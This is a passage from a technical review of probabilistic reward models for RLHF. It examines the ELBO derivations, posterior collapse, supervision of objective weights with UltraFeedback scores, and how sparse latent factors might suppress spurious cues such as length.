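$$\log \frac{\Gamma(\sum_k \alpha^k)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha^k)} - \log \frac{\Gamma(\sum_k \alpha_0^k)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_0^k)} + \sum_k (\alpha^k - \alpha_0^k)\Big[\Psi(\alpha^k) - \Psi\big(\textstyle\sum_i \alpha^i\big)\Big]$$

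$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which equals $(n-1)!$ for a positive whole number $n$, and $\Psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm. If $\alpha_0 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, every combination of weights is equally likely under the prior. If the parameters move to $(4, 1, 1, 1)$, the KL divergence from the prior is $\log 120 - \log 6 - 1.85$, or about 1.15 nats.

The penalties in the medicine example add up to about 2.8 nats, so its ELBO is about −3.0. A model that guesses has a log-likelihood of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ on every comparison, and a perfect model has 0, so perfect prediction gains only 0.69 nats over guessing, much less than the penalties. The KL term is also larger in the gradients. For the careful answer's mean, the log-likelihood contributes an upward gradient of about 0.12 and the KL term a downward gradient of 1.

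### Gradients through random draws

The difficulty in step 7 is that the feature value 1.2 came from a random number generator, and a random draw has no obvious derivative with respect to the mean and standard deviation that produced it. One could instead adjust the mean and standard deviation to make the values that turned out well more probable, without differentiating through the draw. But Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, rejected the usual version of this method because its gradient estimates are too noisy to be practical.

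Their alternative was to move the randomness out of the way. Instead of drawing $z$ directly, the model draws $\varepsilon$ from a fixed standard Gaussian and computes

$$z = \mu + \sigma \varepsilon$$

The careful answer's feature of 1.2 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.4$, since $1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. With $\varepsilon$ held at 0.4, raising the mean by 0.01 raises the feature by 0.01, and raising the standard deviation by 0.01 raises it by 0.004. Writing the feature in terms of $\varepsilon$ is called the reparameterisation trick, and it gives derivatives that backpropagation can use like any others.

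The Dirichlet distribution has no such simple formula. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, found a way round this that uses the cumulative distribution function $F$, the probability of drawing a value below a given one. They hold that probability fixed and ask how the draw must move when a parameter changes:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial \alpha} = - \frac{\partial F(w \mid \alpha) / \partial \alpha}{q(w \mid \alpha)}$$

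The denominator is the density at the draw. The formula is easy to check by hand for a Dirichlet distribution with two objectives and parameters $(\alpha, 1)$, where $F(w) = w^\alpha$ for the first weight. Suppose $\alpha = 4$ and the draw is 0.8, so that 41% of draws would be lower. The formula gives a derivative of $-w \log w / \alpha$, or 0.045. Raising $\alpha$ to 4.1 moves the value with 41% of draws below it from 0.800 to about 0.804, which matches the derivative.

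For more objectives, Figurnov and colleagues draw one value per objective from a Gamma distribution and divide each by the total, which yields a Dirichlet draw. The Gamma distribution's $F$ has no closed formula either, but a computer can evaluate it numerically and differentiate the numerical procedure, which takes roughly twice as much computation as evaluating $F$ alone. Their average error in single precision was about two millionths. Duan and colleagues avoid the issue in their latent-variable reward model by drawing from a Weibull distribution, whose $F$ is easy to invert.

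VRM estimates the log-likelihood from a single draw per comparison, a choice for which Liu and colleagues cite Kingma and Welling. The resulting gradient is noisy but right on average, and much of the noise cancels when an update averages over many examples. Kingma and Welling found one draw sufficient with batches of about 100. *Least Square Variational Bayesian Autoencoder with Regularization* (2017) tested this on a small dataset of face images, using one to eight draws and batches of 20 to 140. The number of draws made no difference to the held-out results once batches were larger than 20. Whether one draw is enough for VRM therefore depends on its batch size, which Liu and colleagues don't give.

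### Gaps in the derivation

In VRM, the weights $w$ and the features $z$ both influence the reward, so they become dependent once the outcome is known. Suppose one response is safer and the other more helpful, and the safer one wins. Either the judge cared a lot about safety or the difference in safety was large. Evidence for one explanation makes the other less necessary. The true posterior captures this dependence, but VRM's approximation, $q(w \mid x)\,q(z \mid x, y)$, treats $w$ and $z$ as independent.

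The encoders don't receive the judge's choice, either. In Kingma and Welling's original method, the encoder receives the same data that the decoder models. VRM's decoder models the judge's choice, but its encoders receive only the text, because a reward model in use has to score responses that nobody has compared. The ELBO is still valid, since it is a lower bound for any $q$, but $q$ can't match the posterior that Liu and colleagues set out to approximate.

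They also argue that maximising the ELBO is equivalent to bringing $q$ closer to the posterior, because $\log p(x, y, r)$ is constant, but this is true only while the decoder is fixed. VRM trains the decoder together with $q$, so changes to the decoder can also raise the ELBO.

The treatment of the text is a more serious problem. The derivation starts from the joint probability of the text and the reward, so the ELBO should include a term for how well $w$ and $z$ explain the text. The appendix removes this term on the grounds that $x$ and $y$ are "conditionally independent of $w$ and $z$". If that were true, the text would contain no information about $w$ and $z$ for the encoders to use. Otherwise, the ELBO is missing a term that would have favoured latent variables that describe the text.

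Duan and colleagues write their likelihood more consistently, as the probability of the preference given the text. The distributions of the latent variables then depend on the text from the start, and the model doesn't need to assign a probability to the text itself. Their training objective still uses fixed priors, like VRM's, but it multiplies the KL terms by an adjustable coefficient $\eta$. VRM's equations have no such coefficient, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

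### Posterior collapse

An encoder can avoid the KL penalty entirely by ignoring its input and always outputting the prior. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it is the best possible solution under VRM's equations as written.

To see why, suppose the weights and features come from their priors instead of the encoders. Both responses draw their features from the same prior, so swapping the responses changes nothing. The average predicted probability that the preferred response wins is then exactly one half, whatever the decoder does. If $P$ is this predicted probability, $q$ the encoders' joint distribution and $p$ the joint prior, Jensen's inequality gives

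$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log P] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_p[P] = \log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$$

The left side is VRM's ELBO for one pair, so no encoder or decoder can raise it above −0.69. The objective is highest for a reward model that has learned nothing, which reaches this limit by outputting the priors for every text and giving every response the same reward. A model that distinguishes between responses always falls short, because reaching it would require $q$ to match the posterior given the winner, which links the features of the two responses.

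Liu and colleagues' reward model predicts preferences far better than chance, so their training must have departed from the printed objective or stopped well short of its optimum. Their code may, for example, multiply the KL terms by a small number or average them over the features. The supervision loss can't prevent the collapse, because it acts only on $w$, and the same limit applies to the features whatever the weights.

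With a coefficient below 1, the gain from better prediction can outweigh the penalty for departing from the priors. At 0.1, the medicine example scores −0.50, which is higher than −0.69. The loss is then no longer a lower bound on the probability of the data, but it still works as a training method. It fits the comparisons much as a BT loss does, adds noise to the features, and penalises the encoders for every departure from the priors.

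The KL penalty can remove some cues, but it does not distinguish spurious cues from real ones. Suppose a cue is present in one response of each pair, and the response that has it wins with probability $p$. Consider a simplified VRM with fixed weights, a linear decoder and one feature that encodes only this cue, with means of $m$ and $-m$ for the two responses. For small $m$, the best decoder adds $(2p-1)^2 m^2$ nats of log-likelihood, and the KL terms subtract $\eta m^2$ from the objective. Encoding the cue therefore improves the objective only if $\eta < (2p-1)^2$. A coefficient of 0.1 would suppress a cue that predicts the winner 60% of the time and keep one that predicts it 80% of the time, whether the cue is truthfulness or length.

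Collapse also happens in practice. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found it in Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that infers a latent vector for each user from that user's past comparisons. Kim and Kim tested the method on simulated users whose preferences came from UltraFeedback, which was also used for VRM. Each user cared about one quality, which was helpfulness or honesty in one version of the data and could also be instruction-following or truthfulness in the other. To detect collapse, they counted active units, the latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably from one input to another.

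| KL coefficient | Active units, two user types, 3B model | Active units, two user types, 8B model | Active units, four user types, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% |

With four types of user, the method collapsed at every setting, even though all the coefficients were tiny. They aren't directly comparable with VRM's coefficient of 1, because this method's latent variables describe users and one set of them serves many comparisons. With two types of user, both models collapsed at the coefficient's lowest value, so the coefficient isn't the only cause. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy preferences are hard to compress into a latent vector, so the decoder learns to ignore an unstable signal. They also suggest that this method's decoder can predict most preferences without the latent vector, because it also reads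 the prompt and response.

The collapsed models were about as accurate as ordinary BT models, so their accuracy didn't reveal the collapse. With four types of user and the middle coefficient, they predicted 57.0% and 57.1% of preferences correctly, compared with 57.1% and 57.4% for the BT models. Kim and Kim's method avoided the collapse and reached 61.6% and 62.2%. It constructs an imaginary user with the opposite preferences and trains the encoder to give the two users opposite latent means. This method can't be applied directly to VRM, because VRM's encoders don't take the preferences as input.

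Unlike the decoder in Variational Preference Learning, VRM's decoder takes only $w$ and $z$ as input. If the features collapsed completely, VRM would do no better than guessing, so its accuracy is good evidence that at least some features carry information. Its accuracy isn't good evidence that the weights depend on the prompt, because the features can adapt to the prompt on their own. A model with the same weights for every prompt could match VRM's accuracy and avoid the penalty on $w$. It would be a BT model with noisy features, and the policy's lack of control over the weights would no longer provide any protection.

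The supervision loss encourages the weights to vary, but the decoder may not use that variation. Kim and Kim tested their own models by replacing the inferred latent vector with random noise from the prior and measuring how much the predictions got worse. In collapsed models, the difference was negligible. The same test would help show whether the decoder uses $w$, but Liu and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a count of active units.

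### What the preprint leaves out

Reading the code would settle some of these questions in minutes, but the preprint doesn't link to any, and no public repository had turned up by early October 2026. Several choices that affect the method's behaviour are therefore unknown.

In the equations, the weight head's input is the prompt alone, but the caption of the overview diagram describes a backbone that processes prompt and response together, with a weight head that generates "multi-dimensional scores" to be combined later with the objective weights. If the weight head reads vectors that already include the response, the policy can influence the weights through its response. Using the vectors at the end of the prompt would avoid this, because language models like Qwen process text from left to right, so those vectors can't depend on a response that comes later. Liu and colleagues don't specify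 which vectors the head reads, or whether it outputs the weights themselves or a set of scores.

The preprint doesn't give the number of features, $J$, or the parameters of the prior for the weights, $\alpha_0$, and both affect the size of the penalties. With 64 features per response, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalties on $z$ would exceed 100 nats per comparison, whereas perfect prediction improves the log-likelihood by only 0.69 nats over guessing. For weights with parameters $(4, 1, 1, 1)$, the penalty is 1.15 nats against a prior of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, but about 19 nats against $(10, 10, 10, 10)$, which strongly favours equal weights.

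The decoder's form is also not specified. If the decoder is linear, one could see directly how much each feature contributes under each weight, but in a deep network $w$ and $z$ may interact in ways that make the name "weights" misleading.

Finally, it is unclear whether PPO receives a sampled or an averaged score. In the medicine example, the careful answer has an average reward of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so scoring it twice with fresh draws could easily give 0.3 and 0.9. PPO can average out much of this noise over many responses, though its updates are noisier than with an averaged score. Best-of-n selection doesn't average out the noise, because it picks the response with the highest score and so favours lucky draws.

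Averaging over the draws removes that problem. With a linear decoder, this gives the same result as scoring the response once with the average weights and features, but with a nonlinear decoder the results can differ. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice in one part of its training by placing the Gaussian on the reward itself and comparing the two mean rewards. An averaged score from VRM would be equally stable, but it would leave the model's uncertainty out of the policy's training. A response whose reward is known to be 0.57 would count the same as one whose reward averages 0.57 but could be anywhere between 0 and 1.2.

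## Supervising the objective weights

The ELBO does not tie any entry of $w$ to a particular objective, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. If the weight head swapped two entries and the decoder swapped them back, every reward would stay the same. Liu and colleagues give the entries fixed meanings by adding a supervision loss that pulls the weights towards a target computed from the scores in UltraFeedback.

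### The scores in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the dataset and describe it in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. Four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following, or whether the answer keeps to what the prompt asked for
- truthfulness, or whether it fits the facts and the prompt and avoids contradicting itself
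- honesty, or whether it expresses uncertainty where it should
- helpfulness, or whether it gives useful and correct information

GPT-4 rated all four answers together, using a written standard for each aspect, and gave a reason for each score. The task did not require it to judge whether truthfulness mattered more than helpfulness for a given prompt.

Turning these scores into preferences requires another rule. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores for one version of their own reward model and used an overall score that GPT-4 gave in a separate pass for another. Liu and colleagues don't state which rule produced their training pairs. If they used the average, each aspect has a weight of one quarter on every prompt, so the labels contain no prompt-dependent weighting for VRM to learn. If they used the overall score, GPT-4's weighting may vary with the prompt, but the dataset doesn't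 record it.

To check GPT-4 against people, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7% of pairs on average, about as often as any two students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). But the students gave only overall verdicts, so the comparison provides little evidence about the four separate scores and none about how people would weigh them. Cui and colleagues also didn't set out to include conversations about safety, so the dataset may have few of the prompts that motivate VRM's design.

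### From scores to a target

The target uses only the scores of the preferred response. Liu and colleagues standardise each score $s^k$ by subtracting the mean $m^k$ for that aspect and dividing by the standard deviation $d^k$. They then apply a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{s}^k = \frac{e^{u^k}}{\sum_j e^{u^j}}, \qquad u^k = \frac{s^k - m^k}{d^k}$$

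For example, suppose that every aspect has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the preferred response has the following scores:

| Objective | Score | Standardised score | Target weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | −1 | 0.07 |

The supervision loss is the KL divergence from the inferred weights to this target, and the full training loss combines it with the ELBO:

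$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde{s}^{+}\big)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the supervision. As written, the KL term compares the encoder's output, a Dirichlet density over all possible sets of weights, with a single target set. Treating the target as a point mass would make the divergence infinite.

Liu and colleagues don't explain how they avoid this, but they could do it in at least three ways. One is to compare the target with the average weights, treating both as lists of four probabilities. Another is to make that comparison for each draw of $w$ and average the results. A third is to turn the target into a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $c\,\tilde{s}$, for some constant $c$.

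These versions treat uncertainty differently. If the target weight is 0.25 for every objective, comparing the averages gives a loss of zero for both $\alpha = (1,1,1,1)$ and $\alpha = (10,10,10,10)$. Comparing individual draws gives a loss of 0.30 nats for the widely spread weights and 0.04 nats for the concentrated ones.

### Strengths and priorities

Liu and colleagues justify the target by writing that the preferred response's scores "implicitly contain the expert's preference weights". But a score measures how well the response did on an objective, not how much that objective counted towards the verdict. Suppose the rejected response in the example matched the preferred one on instruction-following (4), truthfulness (4) and honesty (5), but scored only 1 for helpfulness. If the verdict followed from the four scores, helpfulness must have decided it. Yet the target gives helpfulness 7%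 of the weight and honesty, on which the responses tied, 53%.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. A response one standard deviation above average on every objective gets the same equal target weights as a response one standard deviation below average on every objective. The target therefore describes where the preferred response was relatively strong.

The justification is partly right, because winning responses tend to score well on whatever the judge cares about. Suppose the four scores are independent and normally distributed, and a judge picks the response with the higher weighted sum, giving truthfulness a weight of 0.7 and each other objective 0.1. Winners then average 0.55 standard deviations above the mean on truthfulness and 0.08 on each of the others. If the network has to give similar prompts the same weights, the best compromise between those prompts' targets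 is the softmax of their average standardised scores. This gives 0.35 for truthfulness and 0.22 for each other objective. These weights are in the right order but are much more even than the judge's.

Differences in difficulty can reverse that order. Suppose the prompts concern an obscure subject on which language models often get facts wrong, so that truthfulness scores are one standard deviation lower for every response. The judge's weights haven't changed, but the learned weights become 0.16 for truthfulness and 0.28 for each of the other objectives. If the decoder applied each weight to the objective it is named after, the reward would count truthfulness least on the prompts where answers are most often false. Subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen response's scores would remove this effect, because a hard prompt lowers both.

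### Training without supervision

Liu and colleagues found that supervising the weights with a squared-error loss or a ranking loss instead of the KL divergence gave very similar accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1 left training accuracy almost unchanged and slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs late in training. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the supervision, caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. When they trained policies, removing the supervision reduced the reward only slightly but made training somewhat less stable. If those rewards came from the reward models being optimised, as is usual in such plots, they don't measure the quality of the policies' answers.

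VRM is about as accurate without supervision. Its higher accuracy than an ordinary BT model is therefore unlikely to come from the extra information in the four scores, which the BT model never sees.

The same results weaken the claim that VRM is accurate because it models how people weigh objectives. Liu and colleagues conclude that VRM can learn higher-level factors without supervision, and that supervision mainly makes the weights easier to interpret. But accuracy would also stay the same if the decoder made little use of $w$, or if it undid the effect of supervision on $w$. Making the pull towards a questionable target 10,000 times stronger barely changed accuracy, which is surprising if good predictions depend on good weights.

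A more informative experiment would fix $w$ at equal weights for every prompt and retrain the model. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would have to come from something other than $w$, such as the noise and the KL penalty on the features. Liu and colleagues don't report this experiment.

The claim about interpretability is also not fully supported, because only the entries of $w$ are supervised with labels, not those of $z$. A weight of 0.53 labelled "honesty" may therefore multiply an entry of $z$ that does not measure honesty.

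### Learning the weights from choices

An earlier reward model, ArmoRM, has prompt-dependent weights and avoids this gap. Its developers, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from an existing BT reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top to predict 19 kinds of score from eight datasets. These include UltraFeedback's four aspects, ratings of code style and a label for whether a response is safe. A small gating network then reads the backbone's vector at the end of the prompt and outputs one weight for each kind of score. The reward is the weighted sum:

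$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g^k(x)\, r^k(x,y)$$

The gate's outputs $g^k$, like VRM's weights, are non-negative, add up to 1 and depend only on the prompt. The difference is that each $g^k$ multiplies a prediction of the score it is named after, which VRM's weights do not.

Wang and colleagues also learn the weights differently, keeping the backbone and the predicted scores fixed and training the gate with the BT loss on about a million comparisons. Suppose the gate starts with equal weights and is trained on the pair that differs only in helpfulness. Only the helpfulness weight can help explain the choice, so a training step raises it and lowers the others. VRM's target for the same pair gives helpfulness the smallest weight. Much like economists using the mixed logit model, ArmoRM infers what mattered from many choices between options with known attributes.

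Most of the predicted scores rose with verbosity, so any combination of them with non-negative weights favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The BT model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. The improvement was largest on difficult chat prompts, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test the same model with fixed weights. The attribute scores and the extra comparisons could account for much of the gain, so these results also don't show whether prompt-dependent weights improve accuracy.

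Inspecting the network hasn't settled the question. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, compares ArmoRM with a model that gives a single score. It measured how far through each network the gap between two responses' scores first reached half its final size. This happened about 90% of the way through the single-score model, but earlier in ArmoRM and at depths that varied much more from pair to pair. The library's developers attribute the difference to ArmoRM's gated, multi-objective design. But Wang and colleagues trained the gate on a frozen backbone, so it can have changed only how the head converts the layers' outputs into a score, not the layers themselves. The two models also have different backbones and training data.

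### Training two kinds of head together

Freezing the backbone prevents the attribute scores from improving its features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their model, SMORM, has a BT head with a single score $r_S$ and a second head that predicts a vector of attribute scores $r_M$. Both heads are linear and share a backbone, which trains with them on the sum of two losses:

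$$-\log \sigma\big(r_S(x,y^+) - r_S(x,y^-)\big) \;+\; \big\lVert r_M(x',y') - s' \big\rVert^2$$

The comparisons and the scored responses $(x', y', s')$ can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can use the BT head, the average of the attribute scores, or a combination of the two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training with both losses improves both heads because the heads share a backbone. Their proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. A second set of labels adds information about the backbone's parameters, so their estimates vary less between training samples and both heads make smaller errors. They also show that, because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, the average error in a predicted preference probability is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error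 of the scores.

The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased. To see why this matters, suppose one measurement of a quantity has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4. Weighting each by its precision gives an estimate with a variance of 0.8, which is better than either alone. But if the noisier measurement is also off by 3 units, the combined estimate is off by 0.6 and its mean squared error rises to 1.16, which is worse than using the more precise measurement alone. Similarly, GPT-4's attribute scores can help a BT head if they are merely noisy, but can harm it if they are consistently biased towards a certain style.

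Another theorem connects the two heads directly. If the attribute scores correlate positively with the BT preference overall, the average attribute score $\bar{r}_M$ satisfies

$$\bar{r}_M(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high BT score guarantees a respectable average over the attributes, even when the developer ignores the attribute head. How much it guarantees depends on $\varepsilon$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, BT scores of 4 and 2 guarantee averages of at least 1 and 0. The actual averages could still be 1.2 and 1.8, in the opposite order. A good average can also hide a poor score for truthfulness.

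The bound also doesn't show that joint training helps. To derive it, Zhang and colleagues take the features as given, find the best linear head of each kind, and split the attribute head into a part aligned with the BT head and a remainder. The same derivation works for attribute heads fitted afterwards to a frozen BT model, as in ArmoRM.

The experiments give better evidence for joint training than the theorems do. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback's scores, joint training raised the BT head's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 72.8. The attribute head, which was no better than guessing when trained alone, rose from 50.6 to 63.6. In a test closer to VRM's setting, where both heads of a 3-billion-parameter model learned from UltraFeedback, the BT head improved from 52.9 to 56.4. Zhang and colleagues also report less over-optimisation than with an ordinary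 BT model.

They are wary of attribute scores from language models, citing the 2-billion-parameter model, which learned better attribute scores from HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses than from UltraFeedback's 240,000 responses rated by GPT-4. It scored 55.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 50.6 with UltraFeedback. But their 7-billion-parameter model did better with UltraFeedback, scoring 76.3 compared with 66.0 for HelpSteer2. The evidence on whether GPT-4's ratings make worse training data is mixed.

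### A distribution or a single set of weights

ArmoRM's gate outputs one set of weights per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues add a similar gate to some versions of SMORM. VRM instead infers a distribution over weights, which could in principle represent disagreement among judges. In the earlier example, the unsafe but helpful response A has a safety feature of −1 and a helpfulness feature of 2, while the safer response B has 2 and 0.5. If every judge gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, B wins 84% of the time. If 70% of judges care only about safety and 30% only about helpfulness, the average weights are the same, but B wins only 72% of the time. A single set of weights can't distinguish these two groups of judges, but a Dirichlet distribution with small parameters can approximate the divided group.

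VRM's training objective doesn't reward it for learning this, because uncertainty about the reward difference lowers the log-likelihood term. In the example with divided judges, a distribution that matches them exactly has an average log-likelihood of −1.00 per comparison. A single set of weights at the judges' average scores higher, at −0.64, even though it misrepresents them. With a linear decoder, concentrating the weights at their average never lowers this term.

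Supervision doesn't train VRM to represent disagreement either, whichever way Liu and colleagues compute the loss. A loss that compares the target with the average weights doesn't depend on their spread, while one that compares it with individual draws always penalises spread. If the target is turned into a Dirichlet distribution, the loss is lowest when the $\alpha$ values sum to the chosen constant $c$, however much the targets for similar prompts differ. UltraFeedback's scores also all come from GPT-4, so the dataset contains no disagreement between judges.

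The spread of VRM's weights therefore depends mostly on the prior and on design choices. It may still help as regularisation, because noise in $w$ makes the decoder rely less on very precise weights. To test this, Liu and colleagues could replace the Dirichlet distribution with a softmax that outputs a single set of weights, as in ArmoRM, and leave the rest of VRM unchanged. They don't report such a test, and their baselines include neither ArmoRM nor SMORM.

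## Separating quality from spurious cues with latent factors

VRM passes every feature of a response to its decoder, so it has no separate place for information that shouldn't affect the reward. Two designs from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provide one. The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) of Duan and colleagues splits a response into many factors and can set the weight of any factor close to zero. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which divides the network's representation of a response into two latent vectors and computes the reward from only one of them.

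### Factors that can only add

BNRM takes its structure from topic models, which describe a document by how much of each topic it contains. A document can contain a lot of a topic or none of it, but never a negative amount. BNRM treats responses the same way. A vector $\theta$ of non-negative numbers records how strongly a response shows each factor, and a vector $\Phi$ of non-negative numbers holds the weight of each factor. The network computes $\theta$ from the prompt and response, while $\Phi$ is the same for every prompt. The reward is their product:

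$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \Phi = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

The BT formula then turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. BNRM has 1,024 factors and is designed to be sparse, meaning that most entries of both vectors should be at or near zero.

An example with three factors shows how this can stop a cue from affecting the reward. Response A is short and accurate, and response B is long and less accurate.

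| Factor | $\theta$ for A | $\theta$ for B | Global weight $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Length | 0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

A's reward is 2.60 and B's is 1.71, so the model predicts that A wins 71% of the time. If length had a weight of 0.5, B's reward would be 3.18 and A would win only 36% of the time. The small weight on length also means that a policy gains little from padding during optimisation. Doubling B's length factor would add 0.03 points to the reward, compared with 1.5 at a weight of 0.5.

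Because no contribution can be negative, BNRM can ignore padding but can't subtract points for it. This restriction is useful because it makes each active factor more likely to describe a recognisable part of the response. In an ordinary reward model, a large positive contribution can cancel a large negative one, and neither needs to mean anything by itself. However, training doesn't label the factors, so the network could mix length into the factor that the example calls accuracy. A zero weight on the length factor would then leave some of the length bias in place.

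### Priors, draws and the loss

BNRM treats both vectors as random. The spread of $\theta$ represents ambiguity in the preference data, and the spread of $\Phi$ represents uncertainty about the factors' weights. Both have gamma priors:

$$\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_0, \beta_0), \qquad \Phi_k \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\gamma_0, \delta_0)$$

A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers, and its mean is the first parameter divided by the second. The algorithm sets all four parameters to 1.

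For the approximate posteriors, Duan and colleagues use Weibull distributions, which also cover the positive numbers. *WHAI* (2018), a topic-modelling paper, had chosen the Weibull because its density resembles the gamma's and it is easy to sample. With shape $k$ and scale $\lambda$, the model draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\theta = \lambda\,\big(-\log(1-u)\big)^{1/k}$$

For example, an accuracy factor with a mean of 1.5 and a shape of 2 has a scale of 1.69. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a factor value of 1.41, and $u = 0.9$ gives 2.57. This is the reparameterisation trick again, with $u$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

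Training minimises the usual BT loss plus two KL terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_\theta + \mathrm{KL}_\Phi\big)$$

The main text of the paper and its algorithm write the KL terms in opposite directions. The main text has the divergence of the Weibull posterior from the gamma prior, which is what the ELBO requires. The algorithm has $\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Gamma} \,\|\, \mathrm{Weibull})$, and with that term the loss no longer corresponds to an ELBO. The slip may come from the topic-modelling literature. *Deep Autoencoding Topic Model with Scalable Hybrid Bayesian Inference* (2020), which Duan and colleagues cite for the Weibull posterior, describes its formula as the divergence "from the gamma to Weibull distribution". *WHAI* has the direction right but every sign reversed. *Sawtooth Factorial Topic Embeddings Guided Gamma Belief Network*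 (2021) gives the correct formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Weibull}(k,\lambda)\,\|\,\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha,\beta)\big) = \frac{\gamma\alpha}{k} - \alpha\log\lambda + \log k + \beta\lambda\,\Gamma\big(1+\tfrac{1}{k}\big) - \gamma - 1 - \alpha\log\beta + \log\Gamma(\alpha)$$

Here $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant.

The direction changes the size of the penalty, but neither direction pushes factors towards zero. The table shows the penalty in nats for one factor under a Gamma(1, 1) prior, with the Weibull's shape set to 1, the lowest value BNRM's algorithm allows.

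| Mean of the factor | KL as in the main text | KL as in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

In both columns the penalty is lowest at a mean of 1 and grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. This undercuts Duan and colleagues' explanation that the gamma priors enforce sparsity. A gamma prior can enforce sparsity if its first parameter is small. Gamma(0.05, 1) has about 91% of its probability below 0.1, compared with less than 10% for Gamma(1, 1). With Gamma(0.05, 1), the penalty in the main text would be lowest at a mean of 0.05.

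The zeros therefore most likely come from the function that produces the scale $\lambda$. BNRM uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a factor with a scale of zero is always zero. Duan and colleagues mention that the ReLU encourages sparsity in practice. Both versions of the KL term are infinite when the scale is zero, so a working implementation has to substitute a small positive number or handle this case separately.

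### How much the KL term contributes

Duan and colleagues varied the coefficient $\eta$ on a model with 2 billion parameters and 40,000 training comparisons, and measured accuracy on four datasets. Average accuracy was highest at $\eta = 0.00001$, where the pull away from zero is weak. If all 1,024 factors of a response had a mean of 0.01, the penalty in the main text would total about 3,700 nats but add only 0.037 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 from guessing the winner at random.

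With the weakest KL weight, $\eta = 0.000001$, BNRM scored 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the BT model. In the main results, the preferred setting scored 72.5% with the same model and amount of data. Cutting the KL weight tenfold therefore made almost no difference on this benchmark, so most of BNRM's advantage must come from something else. It could come from the non-negative factors, the ReLU, the noise in the draws, or the learning rate, which was five times as high for BNRM as for the baselines in these runs.

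Sampling the factors and computing the KL terms adds little to training time. Duan and colleagues report that training time rose by 7.7% for a model with 2 billion parameters, from 3.88 to 4.18 hours, and by 1.3% for one with 8 billion, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours. The language model accounts for nearly all the computation, so the added layer's share shrinks as the model grows.

### Why sparsity would remove a cue that works

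Length helps predict which response wins, so it is not obvious why a sparse model would discard it. Duan and colleagues argue that sparsity in $\theta$ activates only the few factors needed to explain a given response, which leaves out incidental details. They also argue that sparsity in $\Phi$ keeps the factors that hold across the whole dataset and reduces the weight of systematic biases that don't cause preference.

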